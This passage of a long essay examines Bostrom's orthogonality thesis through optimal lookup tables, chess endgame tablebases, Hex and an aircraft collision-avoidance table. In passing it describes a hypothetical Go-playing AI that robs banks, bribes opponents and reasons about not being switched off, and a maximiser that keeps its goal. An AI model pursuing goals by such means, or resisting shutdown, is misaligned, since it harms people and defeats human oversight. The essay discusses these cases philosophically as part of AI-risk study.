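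We can learn from the table how many paperclips an agent could make if its goal never changed, but not whether a reflective agent's goal would change, and the strong form depends on that. Someone who believes that every wise mind gives up paperclips can consistently accept that every optimal table exists.

Yudkowsky makes a similar concession about the simplest mathematical formulas for agents. These agents cannot modify themselves, so in theory self-reflection could still undo orthogonality. He answers that researchers have since described agents that reflect on themselves and keep their goals, and that these descriptions all leave the choice of goal free. As of early 2017, such agents needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they considered, so they were far from practical.

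If orthogonality is false, that may not be comforting either. Yudkowsky reports that Christiano gives some significant probability to the idea that only certain goals can survive reflection in a powerful AI with limited resources. Human-friendly goals might be among those that don't survive.

### Builders who would refuse

A wise enough builder might refuse some commissions. This would follow from a view that Yudkowsky calls universalist moral internalism, which holds that any mind that understands what is right must be motivated by it. On this view, if there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, it would not fill in a table for turning people into paperclips, whatever the aliens paid, and only foolish builders would be left to do it.

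*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that if moral realism is correct, meaning that some things are objectively worth pursuing, then a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. If it were really rational, it would also act on that. After considering objections, the essay puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis at about 50%.

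History offers some weak evidence. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the Nobel laureate Philipp Lenard, the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the bomber Ted Kaczynski. Even if clever people are nicer on average, a few counterexamples show that human cleverness doesn't guarantee niceness, though this evidence covers only human levels of intelligence.

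The best-known version of the objection concerns what intelligence means. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also ask whether the goal is worth having. In their example, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a young child similarly reconsiders the goal on realising that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game.

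Müller and Cannon accept orthogonality for instrumental intelligence. They object to using it to argue that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, because they think an AI able to do that would need general intelligence. They illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the machine can reason beyond the game to robbing a bank, it should also be able to consider whether winning at Go is worth the effort.

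The distinction suggests that an instrumentally intelligent planner who is paid to build a table accepts the job, while a generally intelligent one may ask what the table is for. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar distinction but calls the ability to question a goal wisdom, and reserves "intelligence" for accepting a goal and optimising within it. Orthogonality is then true almost by definition, though the paper admits that the boundary is not sharp. Neither choice of words would change Yudkowsky's view. He argues that if an agent can build a shell of machinery around a star to collect its energy, defining intelligence to exclude that agent does not reduce its power.

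### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021) agrees in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals, but doubts that it would change them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is still paperclips because it has not yet changed its goal. It therefore asks which goal would lead to more paperclips if adopted, and the answer is nearly always the one it already has. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed.

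Häggström allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to smash the maximiser and destroy paperclips unless the maximiser rewrites its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it complies. The maximiser would then give up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

He also thinks that Müller and Cannon's complaint about the Go machine rests on an ambiguity. Calling a thought accessible to a machine can mean that the machine can consider it, or that the machine can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any thought that we can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing them would lose games of Go, the statement may be false, in which case a clever machine will not believe it. If it means that killing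 them would break the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree and carry on, since it doesn't care about the commandments.

A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum thread in which Müller and Cannon invited criticism, answered the same example by imagining a decent person in the machine's place. This person becomes certain that everyone they know is in a secret prison, that the people around them are simulations without feelings, and that all real humans will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. According to the commenter, such a person would bribe the opponent, gather power and ignore anyone who said that some things matter more than Go.

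This is the paid-planner argument with the prisoners' safety in place of the aliens' money. It shows that someone with general intelligence and ordinary morals can plan just as the Go machine would, but not that they would do so for the love of Go. Häggström's mechanism is supposed to cover that case by explaining why an agent that already loves Go would keep loving it.

Häggström himself points out a weakness in the mechanism. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent maximiser could not rise above paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that its goal would then never really have been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This answer assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is the point in dispute. He concedes that his appeal to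 the assumption has "a bit of circularity to it".

He also says that his position would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent who learned them was certain to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but does not give it a probability of zero. Armstrong suggested to him that there are also positions in between, where reflection might lead agents towards several possible goals, more than the Tall Order's single goal but far fewer than orthogonality allows.

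Dung argues that even strong internalism would not give us a machine that refuses to do wrong. Amoralists could write excellent ethics papers and feel no inclination to behave well. A strong internalist accepts that such people exist, but says that they only use moral words and don't sincerely judge anything to be wrong. A superintelligence could therefore announce that killing is wrong and turn everyone into paperclips, and the internalist would say only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement. This seems right if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. It doesn't answer someone who makes a claim about how minds work, that anyone who fully understands morality is always motivated to follow it.

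Dung thinks that evidence that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities would undermine orthogonality. The philosopher Peter Railton comes closest to offering such evidence. He suggests, partly from the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a builder able to fill in a very difficult table would usually care what the table was for. Dung notes that Railton does not say this is the only way to build a superintelligence, so the suggestion does not refute orthogonality as a claim about what is possible.

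Häggström's mechanism has also been criticized. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. On this view, an agent that has dropped paperclips as a goal is not irrational to neglect them.

This argument probably doesn't help the refusing builder. A machine that always does whatever leads to the most paperclips will not drop that goal, whether or not dropping it would be irrational. But the argument matters for agents built less rigidly, because we can't assume that such an agent will keep its goal merely because it is rational.

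### Unwilling or unable

A builder that refuses to fill in a table may still be able to do it. The workshop manager who gets half a machine per paperclip makes no paperclips, but could make four. If a builder turns down a commission before starting, we learn nothing about whether it could have done the work. But if it works through the rows and stops at one where the best entry is to poison a reservoir, we learn that it could, because it had to find that entry to object to it.

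*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a real case in which a language model rejected a harmful means to its assigned aim and gave the correct moral reasons. The model evidently understood what was wrong with the plan. Its refusal is evidence of what that model was willing to do, but only weak evidence of whether a model with other goals could have planned equally well.

The orthogonality thesis requires only one capable agent for each goal, so even a thousand refusals to serve a goal G would not refute it. The thesis would be false for G if being clever enough to serve G made every such mind refuse, because no agent could then be both highly capable and devoted to G. That would be true even if many minds knew exactly how to achieve G.

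In a footnote, Armstrong suggests a way around a builder's moral objections. A truthful and powerful being orders a society to design an efficient algorithm with goal G. It promises great rewards for success and destruction for failure, and adds that nobody will ever use the algorithm. The designers then have no moral reason to decline. The same offer would work for a table. A builder who accepted it and got every entry right would show that its earlier refusals were not due to a lack of skill, but would give us no reason to think that a mind like its own could want G.

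## A table that nobody computed: chance and bare existence

A planner might refuse the job or not share the goal, but this matters only if the table needs a planner, and it may not. Somebody could fill in the entries by tossing coins and happen to get them all right, or the correct entries could exist even though nobody has ever worked them out.

### How lucky the coin tosser would have to be

Of the 64 possible tables for the three-turn workshop, four are optimal for paperclips and one is optimal for machines. If we write each table on a card and draw one blindly, the chance of drawing an optimal table is 1 in 16 for paperclips and 1 in 64 for machines.

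We can also measure this luck in bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of options. Narrowing 64 cards to 4 takes four bits, and narrowing them to 1 takes six. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of all tables to optimal ones.

These figures are for tables with every row right, but a table can play perfectly with mistakes in rows it never uses. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of notes on the mathematics of sequential decisions, calls a policy optimal if it does best from a given start and uniformly optimal if it does best from every start. From the workshop's usual start, a random table in effect tosses a coin on each of three turns, and two of the eight possible results yield four paperclips. So 1 table in 4 plays perfectly for paperclips from that start, and 1 in 8 plays perfectly for machines.

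Either kind of luck becomes less likely as the table grows. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) notes that k actions in each of n situations give k^n possible tables. A workshop with T turns has T(T + 1)/2 situations. In T − 1 of them, all with two turns left, the actions tie if the goal is paperclips. Getting every row right takes T(T + 1)/2 bits of luck for machines and T − 1 fewer for paperclips. Perfect play from the start takes only T bits for machines and T − 1 for paperclips.

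| Turns | Situations | Bits for paperclips, every row right | Bits for machines, every row right | Bits for paperclips, from the start only | Bits for machines, from the start only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 55 | 46 | 55 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 4,951 | 5,050 | 99 | 100 |

With a hundred turns, the chance of drawing a table with every row right for paperclips is about 1 in 10^1490. The chance of drawing one that plays perfectly from the start, whether or not its other rows are right, is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, which is far higher but still too small to expect such a table from a random draw.

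A table can be rare without being hard to make. In every line above, the machine table takes more bits of selection than the paperclip table but is easier to write, since every entry is *build*. The forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a program for computing a function has a fixed length, while a table grows with the number of inputs it covers. The rule "always build" is as short for a million turns as for three. We can't find out which goals are difficult by counting tables, because bits of selection measure how unlikely a blind draw is to succeed, and they measure very little of the work needed by someone who understands the rules.

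### Why a best table must exist

Steps 1 to 3 of the table argument need few assumptions. Once we choose a goal and a starting situation, every table has a score (an average score, if the world involves chance), and among finitely many scores, one is at least as high as all the others. Mathematicians call such a proof non-constructive because it shows that something exists without producing it.

This leaves open whether one table can be best from every start. Grand-Clément proves that one can if there are finitely many situations and actions, each step gets a score, and later steps count for less. That table does at least as well from every start as any other policy, including policies that remember their whole history or choose at random. The scores can be any numbers.

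His proof assigns each situation a value, which is the highest total of immediate score plus discounted value of what comes next that any action there offers. A situation's value can depend on itself, since an agent may return to a situation it has left, but we can find the values by starting with arbitrary guesses and repeatedly recomputing them. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, a number below 1, so the guesses converge to a single correct set of values. The best table lists, for each situation, an action that attains its value.

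Unlike the counting argument, this one gives a procedure for constructing the table, but the procedure has to go through every situation, so it is impractical for a table that covers a whole world.

### Following the improbability

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky asks where a giant table came from, tracing its improbability back to a source. He adapted the question from a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played as a boy with his father, who would ask what made a wind-up toy go. They traced the toy's energy from the spring to the child who wound it, then to the child's food, and finally to the sun.

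Suppose a philosopher says that a table reproduces everything a certain human being would do, and that a quantum device generated it at random. Yudkowsky compares this to filling a huge bin with every possible table and pulling out the right one. Almost every table in the bin is useless, so he asks what selected the right one. He argues that if the selection wasn't an accident, whatever made it is probably conscious, and the table relays that selector's talk of consciousness the way a cellphone relays a caller's words.

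The philosopher can insist that the draw was pure chance, because that is how the thought experiment is set up. Yudkowsky answers that the setup is then the source of the improbability. That source can be traced to the conscious person who told the story, and to our own brains, which fill in what the table would reply.

This reasoning applies quite well to the competence of real machines. The essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which mentions Yudkowsky's game in a footnote, considers an AI that could found and run innovative companies for years. Such success would be astronomically unlikely if the AI chose its actions at random, so the essay is surely right to leave out luck as an explanation. It argues that only two explanations work in practice: the AI searches for actions that bring about what it wants, or it has learned to imitate people.

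Competence, though, doesn't have to come from a mind. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that life began with something like a table that worked by luck, and that evolution supplied the rest of the improbability without a mind. The workshop example also shows that a selector may need to understand very little. Somebody could play out all 64 cards from every situation, count the paperclips and keep a card that no other card beats, without seeing why building early helps. If they counted machines instead, they would find the machine table. With a hundred turns, there would be too many cards to try, so a selector would need a shortcut, such as working backwards.

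The reply to the stipulating philosopher applies less well here. If I say, "Consider the table that is optimal for counting the grains of sand on Boracay," I pick out that table, or a few tied ones, from all the possible tables. In Yudkowsky's sense I have supplied all the improbability, even though I may be hopeless at counting sand. We draw on our own inner lives to imagine a table talking about its inner life, but we can refer to the sand table without imagining any of its entries. Anyone can describe the best table for a goal by naming the goal, which is why the existence argument covers so many goals and why it doesn't establish anything about skill.

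### If the draw really was luck

Yudkowsky concedes at the end that a table that produced philosophy papers would not, in his view, be conscious if someone had pulled it out of the bin by pure chance, because he thinks there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. One commenter asked whether consciousness is then supposed to depend on how a thing came about, even when the result is physically identical.

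Competence, at least in the sense of step 5, is easier to judge, because a lucky paperclip table makes four paperclips, exactly as a computed one does. The objection about borrowed competence doesn't apply to the lucky table, since no constructor worked out its entries.

Someone who guesses the combination of a safe is not a safecracker, and we wouldn't expect their next guess to be right. But if they write the combination down, they can open that safe every time. The lucky table is similar. It was drawn by chance, but it works reliably for the problem it happens to fit. It can't adapt to a different problem. If building starts to triple the number of machines, another blind draw would almost certainly fail to produce a table that suits the change.

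Luck also weakens the table's connection with its goal. Every table is optimal for some goal, so randomly drawing one that is optimal for paperclips is remarkable only if we chose that goal before the draw. If people or a program computed a table for paperclips, that history explains why it suits paperclips. A lucky table has no such history, so it is a poor example of an agent that *wants* paperclips.

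McDermott asks what else we would have to take seriously if we allowed tables to arise spontaneously, perhaps as part of the Big Bang. He compares the idea to Swampman, an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance in a swamp. All but an infinitesimal fraction of these tables print gibberish, but he points out that one of them settles every mathematical conjecture of interest to people by typing out a proof or a counterexample. If the answer takes longer than the hour allowed, the user types the conjecture again with "Hour 2" after it and gets the next instalment. Another table composes symphonies in the style of Mozart or Beethoven.

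The table of proofs has always existed in the mathematical sense, but no mathematician has ever got a proof from it. Possessing it might not help much either. McDermott notes that humanity could inspect only an infinitesimal part of such an object in the lifetime of the universe. A proof can at least be checked, but someone who drew the right table for counting sand at random would see only a list of instructions. They would need to know a good deal about counting sand to have any reason to prefer it to another table.

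### Knowing that a winning move exists

The board game Hex shows that we can be certain a best table exists without knowing its first entry. Two players take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetric board. Red tries to connect the top to the bottom, Blue tries to connect the left to the right, and exactly one of them always succeeds. The mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could colour any hexagon, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy, since an extra hexagon never does any harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The first player therefore has a winning table, but the proof doesn't identify a winning first move.

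Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether such a move is hard to find or whether the proof just doesn't identify it. They studied a broad class of games, including Hex, in which players take turns claiming items and the first to complete a winning set wins. They proved that finding a winning first move in these games is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method could solve all of those problems.

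Their proof starts from half-finished Hex games, for which earlier work had shown that it is PSPACE-hard to tell who will win. They turn any such position into a new game with two copies of the board and two tokens, one for playing as Red and one for playing as Blue. The first player always has a winning move in the new game. But taking the Blue token is a winning first move exactly when Blue can win the original position, so a quick way to find winning moves would also quickly tell who wins the original Hex game.

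The result applies to the class of games as a whole, but some games in it can be much easier. In one of them, all the first moves are equivalent by symmetry, so the player can choose any of them. Bodwin and Grossman also observe that there is generally no short proof that a given move wins. A player who guessed a winning move might therefore have no practical way to confirm it.

This is not evidence against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which allows goals to be hard to achieve. Winning one of these games is as hard for someone who is paid to win as for someone who loves winning. But the existence proof would still hold if wanting to win added some difficulty, so it cannot support the strong form either.

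*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses a table similarly against people who think that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. It supposes that two people would exchange at most 10^20 bits before one was convinced that the other was conscious. A finite table could then hold every reply, so some program would pass. The physicist Roger Penrose had answered that a computer might give the right outputs by chance, at absurd odds, but that this would not address how one decides which statements are true. According to the paper, sceptics would do better to argue about resources. They could claim, for example, that any program able to pass would need time or memory that grew exponentially with the length of the conversation.

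Sceptics about orthogonality are in much the same position. In a finite setting, they must accept that every goal, however pointless or horrible, has a best policy. They can still deny that following a table amounts to having a goal, or argue that, for some goals, competent agents would take too many resources to run or to find.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting a further possibility, that an efficient program for passing the test might exist even though finding it would take exponential resources. There could likewise be a compact mind that counts sand superbly and wants nothing else. Bostrom's thesis would then be true of sand counting even if no programmer or process of evolution would ever find that mind.

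## Chess endgame tables: one method for winning and for losing

Anyone can download optimal tables for the end of a chess game, called endgame tablebases. They cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the two kings, except the rare positions where a player may still castle. For each position, a tablebase stores whether the player to move wins, loses or draws if both sides play perfectly, and usually how far away the win is. To choose a move, a program looks up the position that each legal move leads to and picks the move that leads to the best one.

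### Working back from checkmate

Programs fill in these tables by retrograde analysis, which is backward induction for a game with no fixed number of turns. In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) recounts how Ken Thompson, the programmer behind Unix, explained the method to him, roughly as follows.

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
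2. Write 0 beside every position in which the player to move is in checkmate.
3. Write 1 beside every position from which some move leads to a 0.
4. Write 2 beside every position from which all legal moves lead to a 1.
5. Continue in the same way with 3, 4 and so on, until nothing changes. Any position still blank is a draw.

Each number in the table counts the half-moves until mate, where a half-move is one player's turn. The player to move wins if the number is odd and loses if it is even.

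A few positions with king and queen against a lone king are enough to show how the method works. A square's name gives its column (a to h) and row (1 to 8).

| White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | 0 | checkmate |
| c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | 0 | checkmate |
| c6 | h7 | b8 | White | 1 | queen to b7 is mate |
| c6 | h7 | d8 | White | 1 | queen to d7 is mate |
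| c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | 2 | the king can go only to b8 or d8 |
| c5 | h7 | c8 | White | 3 | no move mates at once, but king to c6 reaches the 2 |

A chess teacher would explain king to c6 by saying that White brings up the king to help the queen. The program does not use this principle. It selects the move because the table lists a 2 for the resulting position.

A careless program would mark a stalemate as a loss. Suppose the black king is on a8, the white queen is on b6 and the white king is on e1, with Black to move. Black is not in check but has no legal move, so the game is a draw. The program would mark it as a loss because, when Black has no legal moves, it is trivially true that all of them lead to a 1.

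*Compressed Game Solving* (2024) states the method in a way that avoids this. Let W(i) be the positions that the player to move can win within i half-moves, and L(i) the positions that the player to move loses within i half-moves. Then

W(i + 1) = W(0), plus every position with some move into L(i)

L(i + 1) = L(0), plus every *unfinished* position whose moves all lead into W(i).

The sets W(0) and L(0) contain the finished games that count as won and lost for the player whose turn it would be. In ordinary chess, L(0) holds the checkmates and W(0) is empty. Whoever defines the game supplies both sets, which specify the goal. Everything else in the two equations depends only on which moves are legal.

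A practical program doesn't check every position on every pass. Ronald de Man, who wrote the widely used Syzygy tablebases, described his version in the forum thread *endgame table generation*. After finding some wins, his program steps back one move from each and flags the positions it reaches as possible losses. On the next pass, it looks one move forward from each flagged position to check whether every move loses.

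### From a proposal to seven pieces

The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed something close to this in a paper published in 1965, *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play*. He gave each position p a value f(p), which is 1 if White wins, −1 if White loses and 0 for a draw. With White to move,

f(p) = the maximum, over White's moves, of the minimum, over Black's replies, of f(the resulting position).

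In the text that Haworth (2020) reprints to accompany *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, Bellman calls this equation useless for computation as it stands, because chess has far too many positions. He therefore began with endings that have only kings and pawns. Captures and pawn moves, unlike king moves, can't be reversed, so a computer could solve these endings in layers, starting with those that captures and pawn moves lead to. Today's programs still work in layers and need the six-piece tables before they can make the seven-piece ones.

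Thomas Ströhlein computed several three- and four-piece endings for his 1970 doctoral thesis. Thompson's table for king and queen against king and rook had 1.9 million positions and took half a day to compute on a Bell Labs mainframe. Its longest win takes 31 moves. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) reports results for some six-piece endings, including a win that takes 243 moves.

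| Pieces | Positions | Tables | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 26 billion | Nalimov, 2005 | 7 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | Nalimov, 2005 | 1.2 TB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | Syzygy, 2013 | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | Lomonosov, 2012 | 140 TB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | Syzygy, 2018 | 18.4 TB |
| 8, partial | 500 trillion | Lichess, 2025 | 69 TB |
| 8, all | 38,000 trillion | none yet | 1,000 to 2,000 TB (estimate) |

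The Lomonosov tables are named after the Moscow State University supercomputer that spent six months on them, according to *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014). They leave out endings in which one side has only a king. The first complete set was Syzygy, which de Man and Bojun Guo finished after five months of computing, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. It uses about a third of a bit per position. In its longest ending, the losing side can delay White's winning capture for 1,034 half-moves.

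Work on eight-piece tables is under way. In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess published *Op1*, an account of tables made with Marc Bourzutschky for positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, so the program can ignore the many endings that their promotion would lead to. The tables cover 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in games.

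Lichess does not expect a full set of eight-piece tables soon. De Man was more hopeful in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), where he guessed that they will all exist eventually. He estimated that they would take one or two petabytes of storage, which would fit in a room. Memory is a harder problem. The largest endings without pawns would need 37.2 TB of memory at one byte per position, or about 2.3 TB with a method that uses one bit per position and handles one side to move at a time. Later that month, he said in the same thread that he was writing a generator that divides such a table into 462 slices and never needs more than 19 of them in memory.

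### Masters who could not win, and builders who did not have to

Queen against rook had a reputation as an easy win until strong players tried it against Thompson's table. Friedel remembers masters at a New Jersey tournament calling it easy and then failing repeatedly. The grandmaster Walter Browne, a US champion, lost a $100 bet (ChessBase, *Perfect endgame play*, 2015). Friedel later had the world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov try it together on an Atari computer after a round in Brussels. They couldn't win either, though they were in a hurry.

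Players also fail to win with a queen against a rook when their opponent is human. In a 2001 world championship playoff, Peter Svidler had the queen against Boris Gelfand's rook and, according to the table, could force mate in 22 moves. Gelfand then blundered, reducing the number to six, but Svidler overlooked the queen check that would have won the rook. The game ended in a draw under the rule that allows one after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

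Tables have also corrected textbooks. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive setup with which a lone knight was supposed to hold off two bishops. Tables later showed that the bishops generally win. The grandmaster Jan Timman used this result at Linares in 1992, when his game against Jonathan Speelman stopped for the day in a position that could lead to the same ending. He prepared from published computer analysis and won, as *A Database as a Second* reports.

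It would be useful to know how well Thompson himself played queen against rook, but Friedel and ChessBase record the masters' failures and not his results. To supply the table's moves himself, he would have needed to play the endgame better than Karpov and Kasparov, and no one could find Stiller's 243-move win by judgement at the board. Thompson built the table to settle an argument with the chess master David Levy about whether anyone could make one, not to win chess games.

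The builders contributed the rules, a list of which finished positions count as lost, and the knowledge that marking backwards from those positions would work. Nobody thought of Stiller's moves in the way that somebody thought of each reply Block's machine gives, so the competence was not the builders' in Block's sense.

The mistakes in tablebases fit this account. In *Suicide chess tablebases (stalemated player wins)*, niklasf posted a set of tables for a chess variant, generated with de Man's program. De Man compared them with his own and found that five files differed. He attributed two of the differences to a later correction in his code. In the other three, he found that his older tables were wrong, and he suspected the cause was *en passant*, a special rule for capturing pawns. After he regenerated the tables, everything agreed. Neither man had to be good at the variant, because the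 errors were in how the program handled the rules, not in anyone's judgement of a position.

Block's table could be no better than the people who wrote it, but tablebases play far better than their builders or anyone else. They also exist, and their history is known. A tablebase's competence still comes from outside the table, but it comes from a computation. Chollet might reply that the intelligence was the programmers', since they devised the method. That seems fair, but their cleverness was in solving games in general. Whether the same cleverness serves any goal depends on how much of the method they have to change when the goal changes.

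### Opposite goals in one table

Two players who want opposite results can both use any tablebase. When White has a forced win, White picks the move with the lowest number to mate as soon as possible, and Black picks the move with the highest number to delay mate as long as possible. Browne played against the half of the table that gives the defender's moves, and the other half could have shown him how to win.

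The two goals are too closely connected for this to count as competence for unrelated goals. In Bellman's equation, finding White's best move already requires finding Black's best reply, so a method that could serve only one side would not work at all. The two halves show that the calculation doesn't favour White or Black. That has some value, but we can infer little from it about goals that have nothing to do with winning.

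The different ways of measuring a win provide a somewhat better test. Some tables count the moves to mate. Others count the moves to the next winning capture or promotion, or to mate if that comes first. Syzygy tables also end their count at any winning pawn move, because every capture or pawn move restarts the count for the fifty-move rule.

These tables can give different moves for the same position. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c1, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1, and it is White's turn. Queen to c7 forces the black king to a8, and queen to a7 is then mate on the second move. A table built for the quickest mate gives queen to c7. A table built for the quickest capture takes the rook at once, which lets Black delay mate until the third move by moving the king to c8.

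Here the goal changes only slightly while the rules stay the same, since play from either table wins and a capture is normally a means to mate. Anything left out of the tables' scores also has no effect on the moves selected. Thompson noticed that in a drawn position his program would sometimes give up its extra material, even exchanging queen for rook. A human would keep the queen and hope for a mistake, but the program treated both moves as equal because its table recorded a draw either way.

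### Losing on purpose

Suicide chess comes closer to reversing the goal. Each player tries to lose all their pieces, including the king, and must capture whenever possible. De Man had already written a tablebase generator for it when niklasf asked about giveaway, a version in which a stalemated player wins. De Man's program used a different stalemate rule, from an internet chess server. He said switching to the giveaway rule should be "a 1-line change", and he soon released generators for both versions.

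He adapted the suicide chess generator from his ordinary chess one, and both use retrograde analysis. In the published source code, ordinary, suicide and atomic chess (where a capture also removes nearby pieces) each have their own generator files, but giveaway does not. Shared files handle jobs such as compressing the tables and dividing the work among processors.

These variants change the rules as well as the goal, so they are not a clean test of goal-neutrality. Much of the special code is needed because of the rule changes. The ordinary generator numbers positions by where the two kings stand. This does not work in suicide chess, because a king can be captured like any other piece. Compulsory captures also change how a program has to read the finished tables.

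De Man's six-piece suicide tables take up 318 GB just to record wins, draws and losses, compared with about 68 GB for the ordinary ones, partly because there are many more endings to cover when a side need not have a king. As with the Hex games, the extra storage does not count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, since a player who hated losing pieces would need tables just as large to give them away perfectly.

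Suicide and giveaway chess are the clearest real example. Both have the same piece moves and compulsory captures, and they differ only in the result of a stalemate. If de Man's estimate was right, changing that result took one line of code. De Man also points out that stalemate cannot occur in either game when no pawns are on the board. The pawnless tables for the two variants are therefore identical apart from a label and a checksum, and no one could tell from the entries alone which game they were for.

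The equations allow a purer reversal, which keeps all the rules of ordinary chess except that the checkmated player wins. The checkmates then move from L(0) to W(0), and the rest of the method is unchanged. With the white king on c6, the queen on h7 and the black king on b8, queen to b7 is checkmate, so it wins in the ordinary table but loses in the reversed one, where White should play something else.

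Within a small game, retrograde analysis is almost fully goal-neutral, because it works with any division of finished games into wins, losses and draws. The method also works outside chess, and *Learning to Play* (2026) lists Nine Men's Morris, Awari and checkers among the games that people have solved with its help.

### Why the method stays neutral, and where it stops

Retrograde analysis can be neutral between winning and losing because it examines every position, without relying on anyone's judgment about which positions are good. People often use such judgments to save work. Bellman planned to start his calculation from positions that a person could recognise as won, lost or drawn, such as those where a pawn had just promoted, though he admitted that this might occasionally be wrong. A new queen is a good sign for a player trying to give checkmate, but a poor guide for one trying to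 lose every piece. Lichess similarly skipped endings where one side has just a king and a pawn against six pieces because they are probably uninteresting, but that may not be true in a game where having few pieces is an advantage.

Some shortcuts don't depend on the goal. For example, two pawns that block each other do so whatever the players want. But a planner for a larger world would need many shortcuts. The method for building tablebases uses almost none, so its success is weak evidence that all the planner's shortcuts could be independent of the goal. Christiano's worry about generic behaviour that nobody can redirect to a new goal would apply to such a planner, but tablebases are too simple to test it.

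Goals that depend on the past also need larger tables, as the goal of making exactly three paperclips did in the workshop. Under the fifty-move rule, the same arrangement of pieces can be a win if the last capture was recent and a draw if it was long ago. A table that gives the quickest mate under this rule must therefore distinguish up to a hundred versions of each position. Galen Huntington computed such tables for endings with up to five pieces, and he and Guy Haworth published them in 2015.

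Even with the simplest goal, the tables soon become too large to store. There are about ninety times as many eight-piece positions as seven-piece ones, and a full game starts with 32 pieces. Thompson told Friedel that storing the table for all 32 pieces would mean dismantling a planetary system. The builder must also know exactly which positions each move can lead to and which finished positions count as won or lost. The rules of chess specify both, but someone building a table for counting sand on a real beach would have to work them out first.

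## An aircraft collision-avoidance table and the three things its builders supplied

Engineers who want a table for encounters between two aircraft have to describe the situation themselves, because no rulebook gives the possible moves. A group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory did this for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and advises them whether to climb or descend. The system looks up its advice in a table that a computer filled in beforehand.

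ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large airliners must carry. People wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and uses many further rules to allow for poor sensor readings and unexpected manoeuvres. The rules interact, which makes them hard to change. Version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*).

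### What the table contains

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe an early version in which five quantities define a situation.

| Quantity | Values in the table | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, every 100 | 21 |
| Own rate of climb | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
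| The other aircraft's rate of climb | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| Time until the two are closest horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds, every second | 41 |
| Current advisory, and seconds until the pilot responds to it | none, climb, descend and stronger versions | 23 |

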